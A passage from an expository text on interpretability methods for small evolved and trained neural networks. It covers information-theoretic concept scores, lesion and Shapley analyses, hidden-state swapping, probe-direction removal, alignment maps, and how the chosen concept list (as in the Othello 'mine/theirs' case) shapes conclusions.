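Plotting a separate lag curve for each concept, on the same rows, would settle most of this. The curves for size and direction have to be flat, so any slope in them means that there is a mistake in the program. If the curve for "sensor active" has the peak and the curve for side is nearly flat, the 2013 result is mostly about stored readings. If side has a clear peak of its own, the experimenter can check whether copying explains it by adding the readings from one and two steps earlier to the condition:

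I(side at t−2 : M at t | S at t, t−1 and t−2)

Any remaining information about which side the block was on earlier is not in the last three readings. In this version, "sensor active" would score zero at lags 0, 1 and 2.

Each lag also needs its own chance score. At lag 0, the sensor reading determines "sensor active", and it also determines side whenever a sensor is on. At lag 1 both can vary more freely, so each reading is compatible with more states of the world, which increases chance agreement. This could add to the apparent rise, particularly in 2013, when M combined ten hidden units and two motors.

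### Finding the onset within a trial

Marstaller and colleagues conclude from the lag curves that representations build up during an agent's lifetime. This is plausible because a network that starts every trial in the same state can't hold any information about the block at step 1. But the curves pool all the steps of a trial, and showing that information builds up requires a separate R for each step, calculated across trials.

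Plotting R against the step number is misleading because the evidence arrives at different times in different trials. If a 2013 agent stayed still, the block would touch a sensor by step 3 in half of the trials, but not until step 14 in the last one. Even if a unit stored a fact as soon as the block touched a sensor, the curve would climb for more than ten steps, as if the network were learning slowly. The times are even less predictable when the agent moves, because its movement partly determines when it sees the block.

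It is therefore better to line up the trials on the first sensor contact:

1. In each trial, find the first step at which any sensor is on and call it step 0. Set aside trials that start with the block already over the agent, and count any in which no sensor ever comes on.
2. At each step before and after contact, calculate R for one concept and one unit across the remaining trials. Calculate H(E|S), the highest score possible at that step, as well.
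3. Shuffle the labels between whole trials, as for the pooled R, and recalculate the entire curve each time. Set the threshold at each step so that 95 per cent of the shuffled scores fall below it.
4. Take as the onset the first step that begins a run of at least three steps above the threshold.
5. Apply the same rule to every shuffled curve. If more than 5 per cent of them yield an onset, raise the threshold.

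A fixed threshold is inadequate because bias can push an unrelated unit's score above it. With 80 trials and eight sensor readings, the bias formula gives such a unit an average score of about 0.07 bits at each step, which is higher than a seemingly cautious threshold of 0.05 bits.

Requiring three steps in a row guards against isolated flukes. If the steps were independent, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per step would produce three in a row at a given point once in 8,000 times. But a latch that matches the labels by luck at one step will probably match them at the next, so the rule is much weaker than that figure suggests. Testing the whole rule on shuffled curves accounts for this. Even then, a 5 per cent error rate would produce one or two false onsets among the 30 curves for three concepts and ten units.

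Lining up the trials by first contact can keep R from detecting a stored direction. Suppose again that the agent stays still. A block moving right always touches the leftmost sensor first, and a block moving left always touches the rightmost one first. The current sensor reading therefore determines the direction at steps 0, 1 and 2. H(E|S) is zero at those steps, so R must be zero too, even if a latch has already stored the direction. R can first show what the latch holds at step 3, when a small block is hidden in the gap.

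The analysis in effect combines the sensor readings with the time step, which the agent may not know. Plotting I(E:M), the information in the unit without conditioning on the sensors, next to R deals with this. In the example, I(E:M) rises at step 1, when the latch first responds. If the two curves begin to rise at different steps, the earlier rise shows when the unit stores the information, and the later one shows when memory adds information that the sensors don't provide. When looking for runs in R, it also makes sense to skip steps where H(E|S) is below the threshold.

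A score can exceed the threshold *before* contact because block size affects when contact happens. Until a sensor comes on, a deterministic network that always starts in the same state receives identical input in every trial, so its hidden state can depend only on how many steps have passed. Large blocks tend to reach the sensors sooner because they are wider, so a unit that counts steps can share a little information with size before the agent has sensed anything.

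A late onset is also ambiguous, because the network may be slow or the evidence may have arrived late. For a still agent, the first two readings after contact are the same for both block sizes. The outermost sensor comes on, and then both sensors on that side are on. By the third reading, at step 2, a small block has moved off the outermost sensor and a large one has not, so the size can be determined from the readings. The hidden units update one step after the sensors, so the earliest possible onset is step 3. For a moving agent, the experimenter can use the log to find the first step at which the size can be determined from the readings so far, and subtract that step from the onset.

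### Information over time in other agents

A concept can appear elsewhere in an agent before it appears in the hidden units. In 2015, Beer and Williams analysed an evolved agent that watched one falling object and then had to catch or avoid a second, depending on which was larger, so it had to retain the first object's size until the second appeared. They used information theory to track how information about the two sizes moved through the agent over time. According to Candadai, this was another agent that kept its memory in its position rather than in an explicit internal store.

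For an agent like this, a curve showing how much information the hidden units alone carry about the first object's size could fall to zero between the two objects and rise again later, as if the agent had forgotten the size and then recovered it. Calculating the information between size and the agent's position at each step would show that the position carried the size information in the meantime.

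Beer and Williams also described the same agent as a dynamical system, by finding which states its neurons would settle into if the current sensor input stayed fixed. Early in the second object's fall there was only one such state, whatever the sizes. Later there were two, one leading to a catch and one to avoidance. This analysis is a useful addition to an onset time, because a network can encode both sizes for some time before the difference between them changes which state it is moving toward.

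Time-resolved curves can also show what different networks have in common. Candadai describes models of how the worm *C. elegans* steers by salt concentration. The models had very different parameters, but information about changes in concentration flowed through them in the same pattern. The 154 perfect Markov Brains of 2018 would allow a similar comparison. For instance, if most of them acquired information about direction before information about size, that order would probably reflect the task more than the wiring of any one network.

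Researchers have asked related questions about trained game-playing agents, though often about the future. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used trained probes on DRC, a recurrent network that had learned to play Sokoban from rewards. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make it unsolvable. One concept the probes tested for was which squares the agent would step off and in which direction. The network's plans developed step by step, both in Sokoban and in a small version of Pac-Man.

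The Pac-Man result also shows that the point at which a plan seems to appear depends heavily on the concept being probed. The researchers first probed for the direction in which the agent would leave each square, as in Sokoban, and found little evidence of it. They then tried concepts limited to the next 16 time steps, including which squares the agent would step off in that time, and could see plans forming, although the probes' scores remained fairly low. They suspect that even these concepts only correlate with the ones the agent uses to plan. If they had tested only the original concept, they might have concluded that the agent never began to form a plan.

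These probes measure something like a negative lag, because they compare the present hidden state with a later event. The corresponding measure for the block-catcher is I(side at t+k : M at t | S at t). A high score wouldn't necessarily mean that the network had predicted the block's path. Side is relative to the agent, so the hidden units might be informative about the later side because they control where the agent goes next.

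Sokoban is useful for studying when a concept appears because the puzzle doesn't change until the network acts. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the DRC network's solve rate improves by 4.7 per cent when it receives the first observation ten times, giving it extra time to compute. Earlier work had found that the network often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. New evidence can't explain these changes in the plan, since the view of the puzzle stays the same.

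The test does not transfer well to falling blocks, because the duration of a reading is evidence of the block's size. When a large block passes over a still agent, both sensors on one side stay on for three steps, compared with one step for a small block. Repeating the small block's reading to give the network more time would make the block look large.

### Dating a concept by generation

The plots of R for single units along the line of descent in the 2013 and 2018 experiments give direct data on the generation at which a concept appears. In the 2013 network, some units mainly held one concept and others held several, and the amounts changed over the generations. Hintze and colleagues plotted all three of their concepts in all ten units, for ten randomly chosen networks of each type. In these plots, direction settled early into particular units in Markov Brains but kept shifting between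 units in LSTMs.

Neither experiment has a stated rule for when a concept has "appeared", so "early" is a judgement from the plots. A workable rule would be to take the first generation at which R exceeds its shuffled threshold and stays above it for, say, the next 500 generations. Applying the rule to the joint R of all the hidden units, as well as to the R of each unit, helps because a concept in an LSTM could pass from one unit to another. Each unit's history would then show an appearance or a loss, even though the network as a whole held the concept throughout.

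The 2018 plots sample every hundredth generation, so they can date a concept's appearance only to within 100 generations. Even the shortest genomes undergo about 2,500 mutations between neighbouring samples. If every generation were recorded, an experimenter would still have to undo the candidate mutations one at a time to find which one introduced the concept.

The networks in these plots also come only from runs that ended in a perfect score. If direction appears early in them, it might be an important step towards solving the task, or it might appear early in nearly every run, including failed ones. Measuring when direction appears in the 246 Markov Brain runs that never reached a perfect score could distinguish between these possibilities.

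R can change between generations even if the network stores information in the same way. A mutation that affects only the motors makes the agent move differently, which changes the sensor readings and therefore the highest possible R. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can feed one agent's recorded sensor readings to all its ancestors, as in the comparison with unevolved networks. If R still rises at the same generation, the network has changed how it processes its input. If the rise disappears, the new behaviour probably caused it.

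Yerushalmi and Teicher (2008), in *Inevitable Evolutionary Temporal Elements in Neural Processing*, evolved simulated organisms that had to find mates. Each offspring combined the chromosomes of two parents, so the organisms had branching family trees rather than a single line of descent to follow. To track behaviour over time, they saved 200 randomly chosen organisms during evolution and tested them afterwards in a separate environment. Organisms from later in evolution tended to be better at finding mates (a rank correlation of 0.58).

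The precise timing of a neuron's signals may also carry information. In repeated runs, the information that this timing shared with the environment rose significantly over the generations. Like the rise of R in 2013, this is weak evidence by itself. But in ten runs, disrupting the timing harmed the agents' fitness more as evolution went on.

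## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A hidden unit can hold the block's size perfectly without affecting anything the agent does. In a Markov Brain, this happens when a gate writes the size to a unit that no gate reads. That unit scores the highest possible R for size, and a trained probe can predict size from it without error, but deleting it would not change the agent's behaviour. R and probes show that information is present, but an experimenter has to alter the hidden units and see whether the behaviour changes to show that the network uses it.

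Marstaller and colleagues suggest that using R to test which units represent what helps to separate information that is merely present from "information that is specifically used as a representation". R does exclude some of the information that is present, such as copies of the current sensor reading. But the unread unit also has a high R, so a high R shows only that the network might use what a unit encodes.

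Their supporting evidence is that the Markov Brains' moves came to depend less on the latest sensor reading as they evolved. This suggests that internal states increasingly determine the agent's moves, but not that the moves depend on size, side or direction. For example, an agent could move left on even steps and stand still on odd ones. If its sensor readings carried no information about whether the step is even, knowing the reading would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the next move, and that bit would have nothing to do with the block. Adding the unread size unit would give this agent a high R as well, although its moves would never depend on size.

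### Knocking out one unit at a time

The simplest alteration is a knock-out. The experimenter forces one hidden unit to 0 at every step and reruns all the trials, then repeats this with the unit forced to 1. With ten hidden units and the 80 trials of the 2013 task, this means 20 altered networks and 1,600 trials. Marstaller and colleagues call a unit inert if neither value changes the agent's fitness.

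Both values are necessary because forcing a unit to its usual value does very little. Hintze and Adami give the example of a unit that is always at 1. Forcing it to 1 changes nothing, so the unit seems to have no function, while forcing it to −1 might do a lot of damage. With binary units, the two results are best read together:

| Unit stuck at 0 | Unit stuck at 1 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | No loss | The unit is inert, or other units can replace it |
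| No loss | Loss | The agent can do without the unit, but turning it on disturbs other parts |
| Loss | No loss | The agent needs the unit on at some point, but a constant would do |
| Loss | Loss | The agent needs the unit to vary |

The second row can easily mislead, because forcing a unit to 1 can ruin the agent's performance even if the unit holds no information. For example, a unit that no gate writes to always stays at 0, but a gate may still read it.

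A weighted unit can take any value between −1 and 1, so forcing it to two values doesn't test every constant. Hintze and Adami force such units to 0, which removes their contribution to every weighted sum and comes closest to deleting them. In a Markov Brain, a unit forced to 0 can still affect a gate's output, because the gate's table specifies an output for "off" just as it does for "on".

Even if the agent needs a unit to vary, we can't tell from the total score which concept it loses when that unit stops varying. An agent that can no longer tell large blocks from small ones should get about half of its trials right, but an agent that can no longer move gets a similar score. In the 2013 task, an agent that stays still catches small blocks from 7 of the 20 starting positions and avoids large ones from 11, which gives 36 successes in 80 trials, or 45 per cent. The pattern of failures helps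 distinguish the two cases. An agent that has lost only the concept of size should catch nearly all the blocks or avoid nearly all of them, whereas the motionless agent catches some of each size.

The experimenter can also choose which units to knock out by what they encode. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) uses this design on 20 networks trained on several decision tasks. The researchers selected every neuron whose activity fell significantly as the value of an offer, or of the chosen option, rose. They then clamped all these neurons to zero and measured the change in performance on five tasks. For the block-catcher, the experimenter could knock out the three units with the highest R for size, then three with a low R. The second group is a control, because losing any three units might do some damage.

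Hintze and Adami tested how well relay information predicts the damage from knock-outs in their digit-recognising networks. Relay information is the information that a group of hidden units shares with both the digit in the image and the network's answer, given the states of the other hidden units. It explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in damage in the network they had assembled from ten specialists. The figure was lower in the ordinary network, at least 45 per cent, probably because the information was spread over more units. R would probably predict damage less well than relay information, because it also counts information that the network's answer doesn't reflect.

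### Copies and the Shapley value

A single knock-out can also miss a unit that matters if another unit holds the same information. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, observe that most knock-out studies in biology disable one element at a time, often with little visible effect. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, raise the same concern about genes.

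Suppose units A and B both encode the block's size, and the agent can use either. Its performance stays at 1.0 when either unit is knocked out alone, but falls to 0.5 when both are knocked out. Testing the units one at a time would therefore make both look inert.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by considering every combination of knock-outs. It was designed to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Applied to a network, it imagines starting with all the units knocked out and restoring them one at a time, and gives each unit its average contribution over all the possible orders:

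γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(units before i, plus i) − v(units before i)]

Here v is the network's performance with only the listed units working, and the sum runs over all n! orders. Units A and B can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises performance from 0.5 to 1.0, and the other then adds nothing. Each unit's Shapley value is therefore (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and the two values add up to 0.5, the pair's combined contribution.

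A Shapley value does not reveal that the units are copies, however. If A and B instead form an XOR code, in which only the pair holds the size, they get the same values:

| | Copies | XOR pair |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with both units | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Performance with only one unit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Performance with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from a single knock-out | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
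| Interaction | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The interaction in the last row is what A and B add together, minus what A adds without B and what B adds without A. A negative interaction means the units duplicate each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other. Single knock-outs and interactions are therefore worth reporting alongside the Shapley values.

A block-catcher with ten hidden units has 1,024 combinations of working and knocked-out units. Running 80 trials for each combination takes 81,920 trials, which is few enough to compute the units' Shapley values exactly. Larger networks require sampling.

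Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced this analysis of multiple lesions in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004) and applied it to brain data and computational models of nervous systems. Their follow-up, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), presents it as a way to decipher the networks of evolved agents. In *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (2025), Dixit and colleagues applied it to networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters.

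### Lesions in an evolved game player

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They evolved the network with NEAT, the algorithm used in Picbreeder. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons are inputs, which receive compressed features of two game frames, and six are outputs, one for each possible action. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player.

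They first disabled each neuron and each connection separately and tested each lesion in 512 trials of 16 games. They then estimated the Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orders, which produced about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". Disabling it along with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but cutting only the one through which it inhibits itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

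One of the inputs, neuron −4, excites neuron 0, and the self-inhibition normally keeps neuron 0 quiet. Without the self-inhibition, neuron 0 overpowers the other outputs and the agent freezes. If the connection from neuron −4 is cut as well, nothing excites neuron 0 and performance recovers. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second injury undoes the harm of the first. The single lesions had shown that the self-inhibition mattered, but not that it mattered only because of neuron −4. The Shapley values ranked neuron 0 as the most influential neuron and gave neuron −4 a negative value. The self-inhibition and the connection from neuron −4 had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections.

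Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That seems too strong for neuron 0, since the network plays about as well without it. A Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over networks with many parts missing, most of which would never occur in normal play, so it doesn't measure whether the otherwise intact network plays well without that neuron. The interaction results are less certain than the Shapley values because they come from only 100 sampled orders and an arbitrary cut-off.

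The example shows why a drop in performance after a knockout does not by itself establish that the unit encodes a concept. Evolution added a connection to cancel an input it could have removed. A block-catcher might also have a unit that only suppresses an unwanted signal. Knocking out that unit could ruin performance even if its R is zero for size, side and direction.

### Swapping hidden states between trials

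A knock-out removes everything that a unit does. If the unit holds both size and direction, the loss could come from either. To change one concept while keeping the others the same, an experimenter can copy hidden states from one trial into another:

1. Find two trials that, at the same step, have the same sensor reading, side and direction but different block sizes.
2. Rerun the trial with the small block up to that step, and replace the value of one hidden unit with its value from the large-block trial.
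3. Let the trial continue, and record whether the agent avoids the small block as if it were large.
4. Repeat this for all such pairs of trials, and also copy values from small-block trials into large-block ones.

Matching the step number prevents a clock unit from passing the test. As a control, the experimenter should swap values between trials with the same block size. These swaps shouldn't change whether the agent catches the block.

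Copying "small" into a large-block trial is a stricter test than copying "large" into a small-block trial. Copying "large" should make the agent miss the small block, but many kinds of disruption would also cause a miss. Even an agent that stays still misses small blocks from 13 of the 20 starting positions. That same still agent catches large blocks from only 9 of the 20, so if copying "small" reliably makes the agent catch large blocks, disruption is a much less likely explanation.

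A swap can also fail even when the network uses the unit. If the block is still in view, the next sensor reading may correct the false memory. Swapping after the block has left the agent's view, or holding the copied value in place for several steps, helps avoid this. Swapping one unit is also unreliable if the concept is encoded as the XOR of two units. The reconstructed size then matches the other trial's size only about half the time, whereas swapping both units produces a match every time, so groups of units need testing too.

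An advantage of copying a value over knocking out the unit is that the unit takes the copied value in the same task and at the same step. But that value might never occur naturally alongside the other units' values, so an odd reaction is not necessarily evidence of how the network normally behaves.

### Removing a direction found by a probe

In a weighted network, a concept may correspond to a direction across many units instead of to particular units. If a linear probe has weights w, the experimenter can remove the part of the hidden state m that lies along w:

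m′ = m − [(w·m)/(w·w)] w

For example, if m = (0.6, 0.2) and w = (1, 1), then w·m is 0.8 and w·w is 2. Subtracting 0.4 from each unit gives m′ = (0.2, −0.2). Since w·m′ is 0, the probe gives the same answer for every block. In a recurrent network, the subtraction has to be repeated at every step, or the network can rebuild the concept from new sensor readings. If the agent's performance drops, it was probably using something along that direction.

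Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran a test of this kind on five image networks. They generated images in 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. They trained linear classifiers to find each of these eight basic concepts in a network's activity, then removed the direction for one concept. If the network uses that concept, removing it should reduce performance to chance on the classes it defines and not affect performance on the others.

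The networks passed tests of whether their answers followed the right visual features, whether the same classifier could find a concept in different classes, and whether removing one concept left the others intact. But they failed the tests of whether the concepts caused their answers. So a concept can be easy to find and separate from others without its detected direction controlling the output in the expected way.

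The networks may still have used the concepts despite this failure. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each concept, and their method could remove only linear information. Another direction might have held the same concept, just as a second unit can compensate for one that has been knocked out. Lovering and Pavlick expect other removal methods might give different results. One way to check the removal is to train a new probe afterward. If the probe still finds the concept, the removal was incomplete, and unchanged performance shows little about whether the network uses the concept.

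### When the mapping is too flexible

Researchers can combine swapping with a search for the right directions. They apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the hidden state as a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables between two inputs, convert the result back to a hidden state, and let the network continue. They train the map so that the network's answers after each swap match those a proposed algorithm would give. A high share of matches on new swaps is supposed to show that the network implements the algorithm.

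Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for the task then matches any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every input produces a different hidden state in each layer.
- In each layer, every possible answer has some hidden state that produces it.
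- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, the hidden state identifies the input, as the serial number described earlier does. The map can then in effect look up the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and output a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. Because the map can do this computation itself, its success is no evidence about how the network works.

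Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to decide whether the items in two pairs are equal in both or unequal in both. With a flexible map, over 80 per cent of swaps had the predicted effect even in a randomly initialised network, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm identifies the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, though even after training only the two larger models could do the task.

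One response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the concepts linearly. In the largest language model they tested, a linear map's score followed the model's performance during training much more closely than the flexible map's score did. But they concede that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. If the encoding may not be linear, they see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

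Testing on a new kind of input gives some protection. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training, because it had learned something about the particular names it was trained on instead of a general way to find their order.

The theorem does not apply directly to the block-catchers, because different trials often share a hidden state, and all of them do before a block comes into view. But a flexible map could still fit almost anything. Ten binary units have 1,024 joint states, and the number of ways to rearrange those states has 2,640 digits, but there are only 80 trials to test the result.

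The limits that suit probes also suit alignment maps. The map should be linear for a weighted network, but for a Markov Brain the experimenter should use no map and swap the actual units, in groups of up to four. As with probes, the experimenter should test the map on blocks moving in a new direction and repeat the whole search on unevolved networks. If the unevolved networks match the proposed algorithm just as well, the match comes from the map.

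## How a wrong concept list leads to wrong conclusions

In every test described so far, from R to swapping hidden states, the researcher first chooses a concept to test for. A poor choice can make a network that stores each concept in its own unit appear to mix them across units, or make a network that encodes a lot of information appear to encode none. An example with two hidden units shows how this happens.

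### Approaching or receding

Suppose a block is on the agent's left or right with equal probability, and moves left or right with equal probability whatever its position. All the sensors are off, so R is simply the information that the hidden units share with the world. Unit A is on when the block is approaching the agent and off when it is receding:

| Position | Motion | Unit A |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 (receding) |
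| Left | Right | 1 (approaching) |
| Right | Left | 1 (approaching) |
| Right | Right | 0 (receding) |

Unit A holds the XOR of position and motion. When it is on, the block is either on the left and moving right or on the right and moving left. Both positions are still equally likely, and so are both directions of motion, so unit A scores 0 bits for each concept. But it scores 1 bit for the two jointly, because it narrows four equally likely cases to two.

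An experimenter with only position and motion on the list would see a column of zeros and might conclude that unit A holds nothing. Now add unit B, which is on when the block moves right. The scores in bits are:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B | A and B jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Motion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Approaching | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position and motion jointly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Approaching and motion jointly | 1 | 1 | 2 |

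If the list contains position and motion, position seems hidden in the network. Neither unit alone holds any information about position, but the two together determine it completely. The subset search of Bohm and colleagues would find that position needs two units, and an experimenter could call it encrypted, with motion as the key. With "approaching" and motion on the list instead, each concept has its own unit in the same network, and neither is hidden.

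Conversely, a network with one unit for position and one for motion would seem to encrypt "approaching". Whether a concept is encrypted therefore depends on the list as well as on the network. The memory task of Bohm and colleagues determines the list, because the network has to output the old bits, but the block-catching task leaves it open, because the agent only has to end up in the right place.

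Marstaller and colleagues concluded in 2013 that concepts are most often distributed over several neurons, which represent them "synergistically", meaning that a group holds more than the sum of what its members hold. That may be true of their four concepts, but the same pattern would appear if single neurons each held one plain concept that was missing from the list.

### What survives a change of list

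Replacing position with "approaching" is a recoding. Both lists distinguish the same four states of the world, and each state in the old list matches exactly one state in the new. The recoding only renames the states, so every combination of world state, sensor reading and hidden state keeps its probability. H(E|S) and H(E|S,M) therefore stay the same, and so does R:

I(g(E):M|S) = I(E:M|S) for any one-to-one function g

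This is also true of a single unit, as long as the experimenter measures it against the whole list at once. Unit A holds 1 bit about the world under either list, but how that bit is divided among the concepts depends on the list.

If the new list cannot distinguish some of the old states, R stays the same or falls. The R for any list is therefore a lower bound on the R for a more detailed one, apart from chance scores, which grow with the number of world states.

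The three concepts of 2018 distinguish eight states, but many other lists of three yes-or-no questions distinguish the same eight. There are 40,320 ways to match the states to the eight possible sets of answers. Reordering the questions or swapping "yes" with "no" makes no real difference, so 840 different lists remain. All of them give the same joint R, but they can give very different representation matrices. Most of the 840 consist of questions that nobody would think of asking, but an evolved network need not encode concepts that people find natural.

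Smearedness changes with the list too. Imagine an agent that follows small blocks by remembering which side they are on, and dodges large blocks by remembering which way they are moving. Unit 1 holds the block's size. Unit 2 holds the fact that matters for a block of that size, which is side for small blocks and direction for large ones. Unit 3 holds the other fact. If size, side and direction are independent and the sensors are off, the scores in bits are:

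| List | Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Size | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | Side | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2018 | Direction | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Recoded | Size | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recoded | Fact that matters for this size | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recoded | The other fact | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 2 always matches the side of a small block and matches the side of a large one half the time by chance. It is right about side in three cases out of four, so it carries 0.19 bits of information about side. The same figures hold for direction. Under the 2018 list, two units seem to share two concepts, and each of the two smearedness sums is 0.38 bits. Under the recoded list, both sums are 0. The joint R is 3 bits under both lists.

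Hintze and colleagues ranked Markov Brains as the least smeared of their three network types, using one of the 840 concept lists. The ranking may well hold for many of the other lists, though perhaps not all, because dense wiring spreads almost any information around. Their argument that smearing makes networks vulnerable to noise also depends on the list. An agent's performance under noise doesn't change with the list, so if another list changed the order of the three types on smearedness, the link between smearedness and vulnerability to noise would no longer hold.

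### Black and white, mine and theirs

The same problem arose in a network trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's hidden activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.

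Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of about 20 per cent even at the best layer. For comparison, a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 27 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

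Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes but relabelled each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. They did this because the network predicts moves for both players, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it. The probes' error rate fell below 1 per cent in the later layers.

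A disc's colour is the XOR of "mine or theirs" and whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. A linear probe has fixed weights, but to read off "black" it would need a weight that changes sign from one move to the next. This has the same structure as the block example, with colour corresponding to position, "mine or theirs" to "approaching", and the turn to motion.

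The original labels led to the correct conclusion that the network encoded the board, but to a wrong one about the form of the encoding. The flexible probes could compute the XOR themselves, so they found the board even with those labels. Li and colleagues had also used these probes to alter the hidden activity, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues then achieved much the same with a far simpler operation, pushing the activity along the "mine" or "theirs" direction for a single square. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the relative labels to chess, where linear probes again recovered the board accurately.

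The flexible probes' success gave no hint that a simpler description existed. Someone had to think of "mine" and "theirs".

### Missed concepts and stand-ins

In both cases, the missing concept was a combination of things that the experimenter had listed or could have listed. Such a combination can be closely tied to the agent's decision. For example, a simple strategy in the block-catching game is to move towards small blocks and away from large ones. A unit that encodes "go right" is then on for a small block on the right or a large block on the left, so it is an XOR of size and side. If the sensors are off and size and side are independent, the unit scores 0 for each of the three concepts from 2018. Its column in the representation matrix would be empty, even though it encodes the agent's next move. The joint R would at least show that the unit holds 1 bit.

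A concept that is not a combination of the listed ones, such as the block's height, can escape the joint R as well.

People may also leave out concepts because they have no word for them. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. After reviewing research on networks trained by gradient descent, he thinks they probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, such as a texture that helps predict what is in an image but that people don't use. If evolved networks are similar, a list of facts that come easily to mind will leave out some of their concepts.

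The opposite mistake is to credit a network with a listed concept when it encodes only something correlated with that concept. In a known example that Freiesleben cites, a network can learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose nine out of ten wolf pictures and one out of ten husky pictures contain snow. A unit that detects only snow then shares 0.53 bits of information with "wolf". If "snow" isn't on the list, the unit looks like a fairly good wolf detector.

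Knocking out the unit doesn't reveal the mistake. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. The snow unit comes close to meeting both conditions for "wolf". It is usually active for wolves, and without it the network can no longer distinguish wolves from huskies. Copying its value from a wolf picture into a husky picture would also make the network output "wolf".

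In the block-catching task, the match can even be perfect. If the agent stays still, a large block keeps a pair of sensors on for longer than a small one does. A unit that records whether a reading lasted a long time therefore matches "large" in every trial in which the block passes over, and no analysis of those trials can show which of the two it encodes. Distinguishing them would require changing the task, for example by making some small blocks drift more slowly.

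Jonas and Kording (2017) looked for mistakes of this kind in a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They used these games in place of an animal's behaviours.

They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and some mattered for only one game. Transistors carry out small steps of general operations, such as adding or storing numbers, and a game may fail simply because it relies on a step that the other two don't need. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might mistakenly call the transistor responsible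 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. None of these transistors has the function of representing brightness, and their relation to the screen is very indirect. Jonas and Kording included brightness on their list because it is the kind of property neuroscientists test in the visual system.

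These mistakes are more likely with the 6502 chip than with a block-catcher, because the chip can run any program. Facts about a particular game are mostly in the program and the stored data, so a single transistor is unlikely to encode them. A block-catcher evolves for one task, so its units are more likely to encode facts about blocks. Anyone can check a claim about the 6502 against the engineers' design, but an evolved network has no such design.

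### The weighted networks of 2013

A low R for the whole list is also easy to misread. R for a short list is a lower bound, so a low value shows only that the hidden units add little information about the listed facts. They could still hold a great deal of information about other things.

This matters for the 2013 weighted networks, where R and fitness had a rank correlation of −0.10. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that such networks do not readily represent the world. The networks' moves remained predictable from the latest sensor reading, which supports this suspicion without relying on the concept list.

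Other results fit this explanation less well. If the task requires memory, the weighted network that got 77 of 80 trials right was probably storing something useful. Marstaller and colleagues also calculated what they call synergistic information:

SI = I(X now : X next) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ now : Xᵢ next)

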